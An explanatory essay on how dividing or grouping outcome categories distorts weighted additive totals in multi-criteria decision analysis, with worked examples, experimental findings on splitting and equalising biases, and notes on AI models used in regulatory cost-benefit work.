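# How the choice of outcome categories distorts value totals produced by AI models

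## How a list of outcomes becomes one total

Most public decisions have several kinds of effect. A new road shortens journeys, costs money and destroys some woodland, so comparing it with another road, or with no road, means weighing these effects against each other. A common method is to reduce each option to a single number. An analyst lists the outcomes, scores each one separately, weights each score by how much that outcome matters, and adds the results to get an additive total. Governments have used such totals to compare transport schemes and sites for nuclear waste. People now ask large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to make the same kind of judgment about whether a policy, project or answer is good overall.

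An additive total depends on how the outcomes are listed as well as on the facts. Splitting one outcome into three can change the total and the ranking of the options, even without new information about the options.

### The four steps

The British government manual *Multi-criteria analysis* sets out eight steps for a full analysis. The first steps establish who decides and what the options are, the middle four produce the total, and the last steps check the result.

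The analyst first draws up the list. Each entry is an outcome category, a kind of effect that will get its own judgment, and the whole list, with any hierarchy of headings and sub-headings, is the taxonomy. Six to twenty categories is typical, according to the manual, though a choice such as where to put a nuclear waste facility may need more than a hundred. Next comes a score for each option in each category, here from 0 for the worst level under consideration to 1 for the best. Then each category gets a weight. Finally the analyst multiplies each score by its weight and adds the products:

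V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

V is the total for one option, v₁ is that option's score in the first category, and w₁ is that category's weight. The weights usually sum to 1, which makes V a weighted average of the scores.

In an invented example, a town can pay for one of two projects, restoring a river or building a clinic. It judges both on health, environment and cost, where a high cost score means the project is cheap.

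| | Health | Environment | Cost | Total, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River restoration | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.53 |
| Clinic | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.60 |

The clinic ranks first when each category has a weight of one third, but the two totals only rank the projects. The manual says this kind of analysis cannot show that an option does more good than harm, so doing nothing might still be better than choosing the clinic.

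Adding the scores also requires preference independence, which means the analyst can score an option in one category without knowing its scores in the others. The manual gives trifle as a counterexample. How much someone enjoys a trifle depends on the proportions of jelly, custard and sponge, so a weighted sum of the amounts will not generally reproduce that person's ranking of trifles. One remedy is to merge the two categories that depend on each other, so even the textbook method sometimes requires changing the list.

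### What a weight means

A category's weight is the value of moving from the bottom of its scale to the top, relative to the value of the same move in the other categories. The weight has no definite meaning unless both ends of each scale are specified. Believing that health matters more than money is therefore not enough to justify giving health the larger weight, because the weights also depend on how much health and money change between the ends of their scales.

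*Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, British government guidance updated in May 2024, illustrates this with the purchase of a family car. Safety matters a great deal to most families, but it should get a low weight if all the cars under review are about equally safe, because it then hardly helps to choose between them.

The town's cost scale shows what happens when someone forgets this. Suppose a cost of £10 million scores 0 and no cost scores 1. The restoration costs £7 million and scores 0.3; the clinic costs £3 million and scores 0.7. An official then extends the bottom of the scale to £20 million to make room for a third project, and the scores become 0.65 and 0.85. If the weights stay at one third each, both projects total 0.65 and the clinic loses its lead. The £4 million difference between their costs now covers half as much of the scale,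 so the weight of cost has to double relative to the other two. With weights of one quarter, one quarter and one half, the clinic leads again, by 0.70 to 0.65. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* (2008) makes the general point that, if the weights are held constant, the ranking depends on the choice of scoring scales.

When the range changes, people adjust their weights by less than the theory requires. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* found this under both of the methods it tested. Plain importance ratings do especially badly. In two experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, weights from such ratings were insensitive to the range. A prompt that tells an AI model to rate the importance of health, environment and cost from 1 to 10 asks for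 this kind of rating. Unless the prompt states the ends of each scale, nothing connects the answer to the £4 million.

The British guidance recommends a procedure called swing weighting instead. Participants find the category in which the difference between the best and worst options matters most and give it a weight of 100. They weight every other category by comparison, so one whose difference matters half as much gets 50. Participants therefore have to consider the size of each difference before they assign a weight, but the procedure does not cover how to divide the outcomes into categories.

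### Dividing a category

There is rarely one right list. For most large problems, the manual admits, there is arguably no unambiguously correct grouping of the criteria. Two careful analysts may therefore give the same town different taxonomies, and a sound total should not depend on which of them the town happened to hire. The name for this requirement is split invariance: dividing a category into non-overlapping parts that together make it up leaves the total unchanged. For a category i with k parts,

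wᵢvᵢ = wᵢ₁vᵢ₁ + wᵢ₂vᵢ₂ + … + wᵢₖvᵢₖ

When every part is at its best level, all the scores are 1, so the equation holds only if the weights of the parts sum to the weight of the whole. At any other level, the score of the whole must therefore equal the weighted average of the parts' scores.

Now let the town split environment into water quality, wildlife and flood protection. The scores do not change. The restoration gets 0.9 on each of the three parts and the clinic gets 0.2 on each. The list has five entries, and an analyst who again weights all entries equally gives each of them one fifth:

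- River restoration: (0.4 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3) / 5 = 0.68
- Clinic: (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.7) / 5 = 0.44

The restoration now wins comfortably because splitting environment into three parts raised its share of the total from 33 to 60 percent, although nobody decided to give it more weight. If the three parts had shared the original weight, at one ninth each, the totals would have stayed at 0.53 for the restoration and 0.60 for the clinic. Splitting environment into just two parts is enough to reverse the result, giving the restoration 0.625 and the clinic 0.50. Splitting health into three parts and leaving environment whole widens the clinic's lead to 0.72 against 0.48.

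If health and cost share the remaining weight equally, the restoration overtakes the clinic once environment's weight passes about 39 percent. Splitting the environment category raised its weight by 27 percentage points. In an example from the British guidance, a shift of ten points towards one criterion is enough to reverse the top two options.

Readers who scan a table of scores and count the good marks are weighting every criterion equally, even though nobody would defend equal weights if asked. The manual describes this as a common and often subconscious misuse. For tables without explicit weights, it advises keeping the number of criteria similar under each main heading. *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988) examines, with human subjects, whether people who assign explicit weights avoid the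 problem.

### Three errors, and one good reason to split

The extra weight a category gets when it is split into parts is the easiest error to repair, because only the weights are wrong. Water quality, wildlife and flood protection are different things, and the list records each effect once.

Overlap between categories is harder. Suppose the judge credits the return of fish to the river under water quality and again under wildlife. If value adds up over separate effects, then for two categories A and B

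value of A + value of B = value of everything in A or B + value of what is in both

and the last term, the fish, is surplus. It is large for the restoration and zero for the clinic, so no single correction to the weights will be right for both projects. Someone has to redraw the categories or decide where the fish belong. The manual's example comes from transport appraisal, where analysts sometimes record both the number of accidents a scheme would save and the money value of those savings. Showing both may help people understand the scheme. Adding both counts the accidents twice.

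Whether two categories overlap can depend on what the decision maker cares about. A drug company might score new compounds on commercial value and on unmet medical need, which can look like the same thing because a widespread and serious disease is also a large market. The manual proposes comparing two compounds that have the same development cost and expected return and differ only in how much medical need they meet. If the company prefers the one that meets the greater need, it values medical need for more than the money it brings in, and both categories belong on its list. If it is indifferent, listing both counts one value twice. A high correlation between the scores does not settle whether the categories overlap, so the British guidance warns against dropping correlated criteria unless a causal link is clear.

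The third error is to count means as well as ends. The town might list hectares of restored wetland beside the flood damage that the wetland prevents. These descriptions do not overlap, but if the town wants the wetland only because it prevents flood damage, adding their values counts the same benefit twice. The manual's method for finding the final outcome, the one that someone values directly, is to keep asking "Why do you care about that?" until there is no further answer.

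Sometimes, however, a total ought to change when the list gets longer, because people forget things. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite organisational research finding that a wider set of criteria led to better decisions and that firms often included too few when they compared strategies. Objectives that people recognise only after seeing a master list are about as important to them as the ones they wrote down unprompted.

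Suppose the words "flood protection" remind the town's analyst that floods also drown people, so the analyst raises the restoration's health score from 0.4 to 0.7. With the three categories back at one third each, the restoration now wins by 0.63 to 0.60. This reversal is legitimate, because the analyst knows something about the river that the first list missed. To check whether a reversal is of this kind, the analyst can recombine the split categories, keep whatever the split brought to mind, and compute the total again. The reversal came from what the analyst learned if the new winner still wins, and from the weights if the old winner returns.

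### What AI models already add up

Much of the AI now used in American regulation drafts rules or sorts public comments, tasks that neither assign values to outcomes nor produce a total. Federal agencies use AI to write rules but do not acknowledge this in specific rulemakings, according to the law professor Bridget Dooling, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes the Department of Transportation's reported plans to have Google's Gemini write proposed rules. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool to judge whether public comments support or oppose a proposal, according to Lee's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

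Virginia has gone further and piloted the use of AI for cost-benefit analyses of existing regulations, according to *AI-Empowered Regulatory Reform* by Reeve Bull, former director of the state's Office of Regulatory Management, which ran the pilot. A very preliminary analysis takes about 20 seconds, and a more thorough one, which searches the web for studies to cite, takes 15 to 20 minutes. When the tool finds no source, it makes an educated guess and labels it as one. The output is a "heat map" of rules with high costs or low benefits for officials to examine more closely, and Bull proposes the same for federal agencies. A cost-benefit analysis is an itemised sum. If every item is in dollars, a dollar counts the same in each category, so splitting a category cannot shift the weights. The total can still be distorted if categories overlap, if a means is counted as well as the end it serves,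 or if the tool's dollar figures grow when it values the parts one by one. Bull does not describe which costs and benefits the tool lists.

*The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) estimates only the costs of complying with a bill on automated decisions, not the bill's benefits. Rinehart asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok how many hours a firm would need to comply, multiplied the hours by wage rates the models chose, and discounted the costs over ten years. The results ranged from $620,000 to $8.3 million per firm, a 13.4-fold spread, though part of that spread comes from comparing firms that use automated decision systems with firms that develop them. To extend the estimate from one firm to the whole economy, Rinehart had each model list the kinds of business the bill would cover. The lists ranged from 19 entries for Gemini to 92 for Claude. Rinehart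 then matched the entries to official industry categories, many of them broader than the businesses the models had named, and therefore expects the economy-wide figures to be too high.

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) estimates how much harm a wrong answer would do on each of 15,000 test questions, without using a list of outcomes that could be split. Language models saw four questions at a time and picked the one where an error would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least. A statistical model then turned these choices into one penalty per question. The median penalty is 2, twice the credit for a correct answer, and the penalties range from about 0.07 to 105. On a sample of 1,500 questions, the models' ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with a ranking from 25 human annotators. A judge considering a wrong drug dose must still weigh an overdose against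 a delay in treatment, but nobody can inspect that weighing because only the final choice is recorded.

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, did build an additive total. They compared packages of policies against three harms from generative AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Each package gets the score

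F = αM − βC + γD

where M is the reduction in harm, C the cost and D a rating by lay people of how much they want the policies. The cost figures come from the research team itself and the ratings from the lay participants. M comes from language models. One rewrites short stories about the harm as they might go if the policies were in force, and a model aligned with lay people's ratings scores the old and new versions from 1 to 5 for severity and for magnitude, meaning the number of people affected. A one-point fall in severity adds 0.65 to M and a one-point fall in magnitude adds 0.35.

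The result depends heavily on α, β and γ, and the method lets policymakers see this. When the three are balanced, only a few cheap and popular policies are chosen, but when harm reduction is emphasised, the chosen packages are large and varied. The weights inside M deserve as much scrutiny. Because severity and magnitude are added together, a one-point fall in severity counts for the same 0.65 whether the harm affects a handful of people or most of society. That is hard to reconcile with preference independence, since easing a harm is surely worth more when more people suffer it. The 0.65 and 0.35 weights also apply only to this list. If an analyst split severity into financial and psychological severity, they would have to divide the 0.65 between the two, or M would give severity more weight than Barnett and colleagues intended.

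## What happens to a category's weight when it is split

An analyst who splits a category can keep its total weight unchanged by dividing that weight among the parts. In most applications, however, the weights come from people who see only the final list and judge each entry afresh. If the list has separate entries for water quality, wildlife and flood protection, these people have to work out on their own that the three together should get the same weight as a single "environment" entry. Experiments since the 1980s have found that people mostly do not do this. The proposed explanations make different predictions about who will make errors and in which direction.

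### Three headings in more or less detail

Weber and colleagues asked people to weight the three broad objectives of a decision. The objectives stayed the same, but the number of outcome categories describing them varied from three, one for each objective, to six. Objectives described in more detail got significantly more weight than the others, an effect called the splitting bias. Under split invariance, an objective would have kept the same weight however many categories it was split into.

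The bias appeared with several weighting techniques of two kinds. In a decomposed technique, people judge the categories themselves, for instance by giving each one points. In a holistic technique, they judge complete options, and the analyst infers the weights that best explain those judgments. For example, the town's residents might rate a dozen imaginary projects, some good for the river and some good for patients, without saying how much the environment matters. The bias was somewhat weaker with holistic techniques, but still present.

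Weber and colleagues attribute the bias to salience and availability: people notice an outcome more, and recall it more easily, when it is stated explicitly. That would explain the gap between the techniques fairly well. A resident who rates a whole project still reads three lines about the environment and one about health, even without assigning points to each entry.

Another possible explanation is that people adjust weights too little when a category shrinks, as they do when a range changes. Cleaner water alone is a smaller improvement than cleaner water, more wildlife and fewer floods together, so each part should weigh less than the whole did. Adjusting too little leaves the parts with too much weight, which can account for the splitting bias, according to Marttunen, Belton and Lienert in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (2018). All five splitting experiments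 in their review found a difference between the split and unsplit weights. Most experiments on weighting used students and hypothetical decisions with only a few objectives.

### Averages and individuals

Ten years after the first results, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, objected that researchers had interpreted them using averages over large groups, which may not describe anyone in the group. Averages also tend towards equal weights. Suppose three residents each put 0.6 on a different category and 0.2 on each of the other two. Their average is one third for every category, although none of them weights the categories equally.

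Pöyhönen's doctoral thesis, *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (1998), which collects this work, includes real data from people who weighted two objectives, one with two parts and the other with four. On average, the second objective got about half of the weight as a whole and 0.64 as four parts. This looks like an ordinary splitting bias, although one person in the group gave the objective almost the same weight both ways, 0.77 as a whole and 0.79 in parts.

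The objection is weaker than it might seem. If every member of a group gave a category's parts the same total weight as the whole category, the group averages would also match, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The rise to 0.64 therefore means that some members changed their weights. But the average doesn't show how many did, by how much, or whether some members' weights fell.

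In an experiment, *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen, 2001) found that splitting a category could lower its weight as well as raise it, depending on the person and the structure of the list. Splitting could also change which category ranked highest. Some of this variation must be noise, since few people would give identical weights to the same list twice. But the paper also proposes a systematic cause called unadjustment, in which people's numbers mainly reflect the order in which they rank the categories and only loosely reflect how strongly they prefer one to another.

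Pöyhönen's comparison of weighting methods shows that people can rank categories in the same order under two methods but give them different weights. In SMART, a common method, people give 10 points to the least important category and work upwards in multiples of ten, writing for example 10, 20, 40 and 70. In swing weighting, they start by giving 100 points to the most important category, and the same people may write 100, 90, 80 and 70. When each score is divided by the total for its method, the top category weighs 0.50 under SMART and 0.29 under swing weighting, and the bottom category weighs 0.07 under SMART and 0.21 under swing weighting.

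Answers of this kind can raise or lower a weight. For example, a resident might have true weights of 0.40 for environment, 0.35 for health and 0.25 for cost, and always give one point to the least important entry, two to the next, and so on. Each split divides a category into equal halves.

| List shown to the resident | Environment | Health | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three whole categories | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
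| Environment in two parts | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Cost in two parts | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Splitting environment cuts its weight from 0.50 to 0.30, because each half now ranks below cost and together they get only three of the ten points. Splitting cost, the least important category, nearly doubles its weight. The resident ranked every entry correctly each time. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen likewise say that methods that calculate weights from a ranking alone can easily give biased weights when someone changes the structure of the list. Pöyhönen adds that this happens even to a fully consistent decision maker.

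The weighting procedure explains the rest of the effect. The weights must sum to 1, so any points given to a new entry come out of the other entries' shares, even if the person assigning them never meant to give health less weight.

### What training achieved

A warning may be all people need to avoid these biases. Pöyhönen repeated the designs of the original studies with small groups who had learned more about the method, and found signs that awareness reduces the biases. The thesis calls these experiences very preliminary.

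Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, ran a larger test on a real decision about how to regulate a connected lake and river. They had local residents and university students weight the consequences using lists with different structures, and examined whether instruction and training could reduce or eliminate the splitting bias. The same participants weighted more than one list, so the comparison does not depend on group averages. Most of the students avoided the bias, but nearly all of the residents showed it. The total weight residents gave a set of categories grew in proportion to the number of sub-categories included, roughly as it would if they had given every entry the same weight.

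Training may not explain the students' success, because the two groups also differed in other ways. Students are usually more at ease with numbers, and Marttunen and colleagues report that some of these students treated the task as a calculation exercise in which the aim was to minimise the bias. A student who remembers giving water a weight of 0.3 can satisfy split invariance by making the three new entries add up to 0.3. This is a good way to get consistent weights, but it is weak evidence that training helps people see what they value, and the original 0.3 may have been wrong.

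The residents' result is more worrying, because a public analysis of this kind is done largely to find out what local people want. Marttunen and colleagues list the study among those in which the bias appeared even though participants were told to avoid it.

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, place splitting among the biases that are difficult to correct, which tend to persist despite logic, decomposition and training. The 1988 study, which von Winterfeldt co-wrote, attributed the bias to what comes easily to mind. The 2015 review has a separate class for errors with that cause, but it lists splitting among the errors people make in turning a stimulus into a response. This is closer to Pöyhönen's account, in which people know what they prefer but make errors when they turn it into numbers. The recommended remedies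 mostly concern the question put to the participant. Analysts should avoid splits that leave one part much heavier than another, ask for ratios ("how many times as important?") instead of having people distribute points, and weight the list hierarchically.

### Weighting by headings in 61 real decisions

In hierarchical weighting, people first divide the weight among the main headings and then divide each heading's share among the categories beneath it. If environment gets 0.3 and water quality gets half of that, water quality has a weight of 0.15. In non-hierarchical weighting, people weight all the lowest-level categories at once. Under the hierarchical procedure, the parts of environment can never add up to more than environment received. This prevents the splitting bias as long as the number of categories under a heading doesn't affect the weight people give that heading. Some analysts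 therefore hide the sub-categories until participants have weighted the headings.

Marttunen and colleagues examined how weights behave outside the laboratory. They collected 61 environmental and energy cases from 25 countries, containing 230 weight profiles. A weight profile is a full set of weights, either from one person or averaged over a group. Only one of the papers reports non-hierarchical weighting. The cases allow comparisons between long and short lists and between lopsided and balanced ones. They cannot be used to test the splitting bias directly, because that would require people to weight the same decision twice, once with a category whole and once with it divided.

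The lists ran from 3 to 51 categories. The heaviest category weighed 0.40 on average in lists of five or fewer and 0.18 in lists of more than fifteen. The proportion of categories with a weight of 0.05 or less rose from 3 to 71 percent. Much of this is arithmetic, because a fixed total is divided among more categories, and some of it comes from the response scale. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), a popular method, people compare two categories at a time on a scale from 1 to 9. Someone who thinks one category is overwhelmingly important can give it at most nine times the weight of each of the others, which is a weight of 0.75 in a list of four but 0.50 in a list of ten.

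The effect can matter for a decision. In three cases with 17 to 27 categories, the five to eight lightest together weighed as much as the heaviest. An option could lose on the outcome people cared about most and make up for it on a few outcomes they cared about much less. Marttunen and colleagues suggest looking hard for ways to simplify any list that starts with more than 15 categories.

Marttunen and colleagues then examined 23 cases in which some headings had more categories than others. In 71 percent of the 103 profiles, the average category under the smallest heading weighed more than the average category under the largest. They call this the asymmetry bias. In about a third of the profiles, the difference in weight roughly matched the difference in size, so if one heading had four times as many categories as the other, each of its categories got about a quarter of the weight. Those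 participants had in effect given the two headings equal totals. In the paper's example, one heading has two categories and another has five, and all seven are equally important. The second heading should therefore get 2.5 times the weight of the first. If a participant weights the headings equally, the first two categories get 0.25 each and the other five get 0.10 each.

Whether such weights are mistaken depends on what the seven categories are. If they are seven separate outcomes of equal importance, the participant has given five of them too little weight. But if the second heading is a single outcome that an analyst has divided into five parts, each part should weigh less, and equal totals for the two headings may be right. A heading that satisfies split invariance will therefore look asymmetric in a comparison of averages. Marttunen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can determine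 how well the weights in these cases captured the participants' preferences. The 71 percent is good evidence that hierarchical weights depend on the headings, but much weaker evidence that the weights are wrong.

Weights that depend on the headings are also a problem, because someone has to choose the headings. In the same collection of cases, cost had an average weight of 0.15 as a main heading and 0.10 as a category under another heading. These were different decisions with different participants, so the gap could have other causes. However, the review also cites three experiments in which a category got more weight when it was higher in the hierarchy. An analyst who weights hierarchically to keep a detailed breakdown of the environment from inflating its weight may therefore inflate the weight of cost by making it a main heading.

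### Do people give everything the same weight?

Both the residents by the lake and the participants who gave unequal headings equal totals behaved as if they wanted to treat every entry alike, a tendency researchers call the equalising bias. To test for it, Marttunen and colleagues compared the lightest and heaviest main headings in 96 profiles from ten cases. The lightest averaged 0.15 and the heaviest 0.43, and only 5 percent of the profiles came close to equality. They also looked at cases with economic, social and environmental headings, the three pillars of sustainability, which people might be especially inclined to weight equally. In only 5 of 55 profiles was the lightest heading more than three quarters as heavy as the heaviest. They found no evidence of the bias.

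Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021), in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, found equalizing bias, the tendency to give different considerations similar weights. They asked 146 university students to weight the considerations in choosing a form of public transport, using five methods. The bias was stronger with swing weighting, SMART and plain point allocation, and weaker with AHP and the best-worst method, which both use pairwise comparison. Arranging the considerations in a hierarchy reduced the bias in all five methods.

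The two findings can be reconciled by differences in the weighting methods and the people involved. Nearly all of the field cases for which the procedure is known used hierarchical weighting, and 20 of the 61 used AHP, so the field sample leans towards conditions in which the students showed less of the bias. Marttunen and colleagues also suggest that the tendency towards equal weights may be stronger in people with little interest in the decision and no clear preferences, a description that fits students in an experiment more often than stakeholders in a dispute over a dam.

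AHP's smaller bias does not make its weights more accurate. On its scale, the smallest step away from equality, from 1 to 2, moves a pair of weights from 50–50 to 67–33, whereas the step from 8 to 9 barely changes them. A person with a slight preference has to report either no preference or a large one, so uneven weights may reflect the scale as much as the person's preferences.

The field test is also stricter than the theory requires, because it checks for nearly equal weights. People might be pulled only partway towards equality and still give quite different weights, and that partial pull is enough to produce a splitting bias.

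### Starting from equal shares

Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, built a correction on this idea. They conjecture that people begin by giving every entry the same share, move the weights towards what they actually value, and stop too early. Psychologists call such a procedure anchoring and adjustment, and here the anchor is the equal share. In its simplest form,

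elicited weight = (1 − k) × true weight + k/n

where n is the number of categories on the list and k, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull. At k = 0 people report their true weights. At k = 1 they give every category 1/n.

Suppose the town's true weights are 0.5 for health, 0.3 for environment and 0.2 for cost, and k is 0.5. With these three categories, environment gets half of 0.3 plus half of one third, or about 0.32. If environment is split into three equal parts, there are five categories, and each part has a true weight of 0.1. Each part then gets half of 0.1 plus half of one fifth, or 0.15, so environment gets 0.45 in total. The project scores stay the same, and each part of environment has the score environment had before the split.

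| | True weights | Elicited, three categories | Elicited, five categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Environment | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Cost | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Total for river restoration | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Total for clinic | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

With three categories, the clinic wins comfortably even though the pull distorts every weight, but with five, the restoration wins. This happens even though the five weights are not equal and health weighs more than twice as much as any single part of the environment.

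The ratio between the largest and smallest weights can grow as a list gets longer even if people are drawn to equal weights. In the table, it rises from about 1.6 with three categories to 2.3 with five, because splitting creates small weights faster than the pull towards equality can level them. Marttunen and colleagues point out that the ratio also grew with longer lists in the 1988 experiment. That growth is therefore weaker evidence against equalising than it seems.

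The size of the shift does not depend on how much anyone cares about the category. When one of three categories is split into m parts, the formula gives it an extra

k × (m/(m + 2) − 1/3)

and the true weight appears nowhere in this expression. With k at 0.5, two parts add 8 percentage points, three parts add 13 and four add 17. A category that matters to nobody would gain as much from being described in detail as one that matters to everyone.

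Each further part adds less than the one before. Guhling and Römeis (2026), in *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk*, saw a similar tapering in a different task, in which people chose between gambles laid out in a table. Splitting one event into two raised the share of people choosing the gamble that did better in that event by about 19.5 percentage points, and further splits added progressively less. They argue that the effect also depends on where in the display the new parts stand, and the equal-shares formula has no term for position. (People show a comparable pull when they divide probability among events, where it goes by the name of partition dependence.)

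Evidence that anchors matter also comes from the step before weighting, when people judge how good each level of an outcome is. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* reports an experiment with 320 people in which the starting point offered by the analyst could change these judgments, and therefore the overall value of the options. The analyst could vary that anchor at will, whereas people are thought to start from equal shares on their own, so experimenters have to infer that anchor from the answers.

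This makes the inference risky when the answers are averages. Under the formula, splitting a category never lowers its weight, but it did for some people in the 2001 experiment. Answers that record only a ranking can explain both these decreases and the apparent equal-shares anchor. Suppose each member of a group gives 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to five entries, and every ranking is equally common. Each entry then averages 3 points out of 15, or one fifth, so three environmental entries together average 0.6. The group looks as if k were 1, although no member started from equal shares or ended with them.

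Real averages behave somewhat like this. The review by Marttunen and colleagues lists four studies in which the average weight over a large group tended towards 1/n. In Pöyhönen's example, the objective with four of the six parts averaged 0.64, close to four sixths (0.67). The formula may therefore describe a group's average well but few of its members.

Balanced structuring, the remedy favoured by Hämäläinen and Alaja, can stop a heading from gaining weight through extra detail. If health, environment and cost each have three entries, equal shares give each heading one third. With k at 0.5, environment gets 0.32 however its entries are worded. The weights are still pulled towards one third, and that pull depends on the decision to have three headings. Balancing also makes it tempting to invent a third entry for cost to fill a gap, and an invented entry may well overlap with the other two.

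### Estimating the pull and taking it out

A single set of weights cannot show how strong the pull is. A resident who gives environment 0.32 might value it at 0.32 and feel no pull, or value it at 0.30 with k at 0.5. Jacobi and Hobbs therefore asked employees of an electric utility to weight the environmental and economic attributes of alternatives for expanding the electricity system twice, once hierarchically and once non-hierarchically. In their model, people start from equal shares within every division of the list. The anchor for a category then differs between the two procedures while its true weight stays the same, so the gap between a person's two answers helps to estimate the strength of the pull.

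The simple formula shows how this works, though Jacobi and Hobbs estimated their own model. Imagine a resident who gives environment 0.317 as one of three headings and a total of 0.45 when its three parts stand in a single list of five. The anchors are 1/3 and 3/5. The answers differ by 0.133 and the anchors by 0.267, so k is 0.133/0.267, or 0.5. Removing the pull from the second answer gives

true weight = (0.45 − 0.5 × 0.6) / 0.5 = 0.30

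and the first answer gives the same result.

For the utility's employees, the estimates supported the hypothesis of a bias consistent with anchoring and adjustment. Jacobi and Hobbs then compared how the expansion alternatives ranked under the elicited and corrected weights, and calculated the value lost by relying on the elicited ones. Value loss is a more useful measure than how far the weights shift, because distorted weights may still rank the best option first. In the town's table, the weights from the three-category list are all wrong, but no value is lost because the clinic still ranks first. The weights from the five-category list put the restoration first. On the true weights, the restoration is worth 0.53 and the clinic 0.65, so choosing the restoration loses 0.12.

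The correction assumes that the pull towards equal weights works the same way under both procedures. The students' results cast doubt on this, because hierarchical structuring reduced their equalising bias. Suppose k is 0.5 in the single list but only 0.2 under the headings. The calculation above still estimates the weight of environment at 0.28, close to the true 0.30. For health, whose true weight is 0.5, it gives a k of 0.875 and estimates the weight at 1.4, which is impossible. Estimating one k from all the categories at once would hide this impossible result, but k would still differ between the two procedures.

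Weights of zero are another difficulty, because under the formula anyone who feels some pull towards equal shares gives every category at least a little weight. In the field cases, about 5 percent of the weights were exactly zero. Three quarters of those came from three cases, so the habit is not widespread. But people who give a category zero weight are not adjusting too little from 1/n, and correcting their answers as if they were would produce negative weights.

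Pöyhönen's own proposal needs no estimate of k. Under it, the analyst checks for biases throughout the weighting, with extra questions about what happens when a category is divided, and shows any inconsistency to the person who produced it. A resident who gave environment 0.32 as a whole, but a total of 0.45 when it was split into parts, would see both numbers and have to say which is right. The formula would give 0.30, but the resident might have a reason for 0.45, such as a flood they did not think of when they saw only the word "environment".

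## How naming the parts of a category changes its judged likelihood and value

A cost-benefit analysis with every item in pounds has no importance weights to distort, but it usually includes probabilities. If a scheme has a 20 percent chance of causing £20 million of damage, the expected cost is £4 million. When there are few records to go on, someone has to estimate that probability. If they estimate 30 percent instead because the causes of the damage were listed, the expected cost rises to £6 million, even though the risk is the same.

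Unpacking a category means naming its parts in its description without changing what it covers. "Death from homicide" and "death from homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" cover the same deaths, so they should get the same probability. In an experiment by Rottenstreich and Tversky (1997), people gave the second description a higher probability.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, which the theory calls hypotheses, and not to the events themselves. Each hypothesis has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence the judge sees for it. When exactly one of two hypotheses A and B must be true, the judged probability of A is

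P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) is the support for A. If a flood has support of 2 and no flood has support of 8, the judged probability of a flood is 0.20. Support can come from data, such as a homicide rate, or from an impression, such as how closely a student resembles the stereotype of an engineer.

The theory also relates a category to its parts. If A₁ and A₂ do not overlap and together make up A, then

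s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

The left-hand inequality is the unpacking effect, described in 1994. A category gets at least as much support when its parts are named as it does under its plain name, because the list may remind people of possibilities they had forgotten or make familiar ones more prominent. Rottenstreich and Tversky added the right-hand inequality in 1997. A list judged as a whole gets no more support than its parts get in total when each is judged separately.

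Together, the two inequalities imply that separately judged probabilities will add up to too much. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, explain this with five films nominated for an Oscar. Someone judging one film's chances compares it with "some other film wins". Grouping the four rivals under that description reduces their support, so the one film's chances are judged too high. The same happens when each of the other films is judged, and the five probabilities sum to more than 1. This is called subadditivity, because the whole is given a lower probability than the sum of its separately judged parts. With only two films, the alternative to each is a single film, so the two probabilities should sum to 1.

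### Prognoses that add up to 164 percent

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this on 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University. All of them read about a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack, and each judged the probability of one of four outcomes. The average was 14 percent for dying in hospital, 26 percent for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55 percent for living between one and ten years, and 69 percent for living longer. Exactly one of the four must happen, yet the averages sum to 164 percent. All four were also higher than the frequencies in the medical literature. Naming one period seems to have drawn the physicians' attention to it at the expense of the others. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, since every physician knows that a patient might live for five more years.

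Redelmeier and colleagues gave the same case to 149 medical students. Half judged the chance that the man would survive his stay in hospital, and the other half judged the chance that he would die there. The averages were 78 and 21 percent, which sum to 99. If people simply overrated whatever they were asked about, these two complementary outcomes should also have summed to more than 100 percent.

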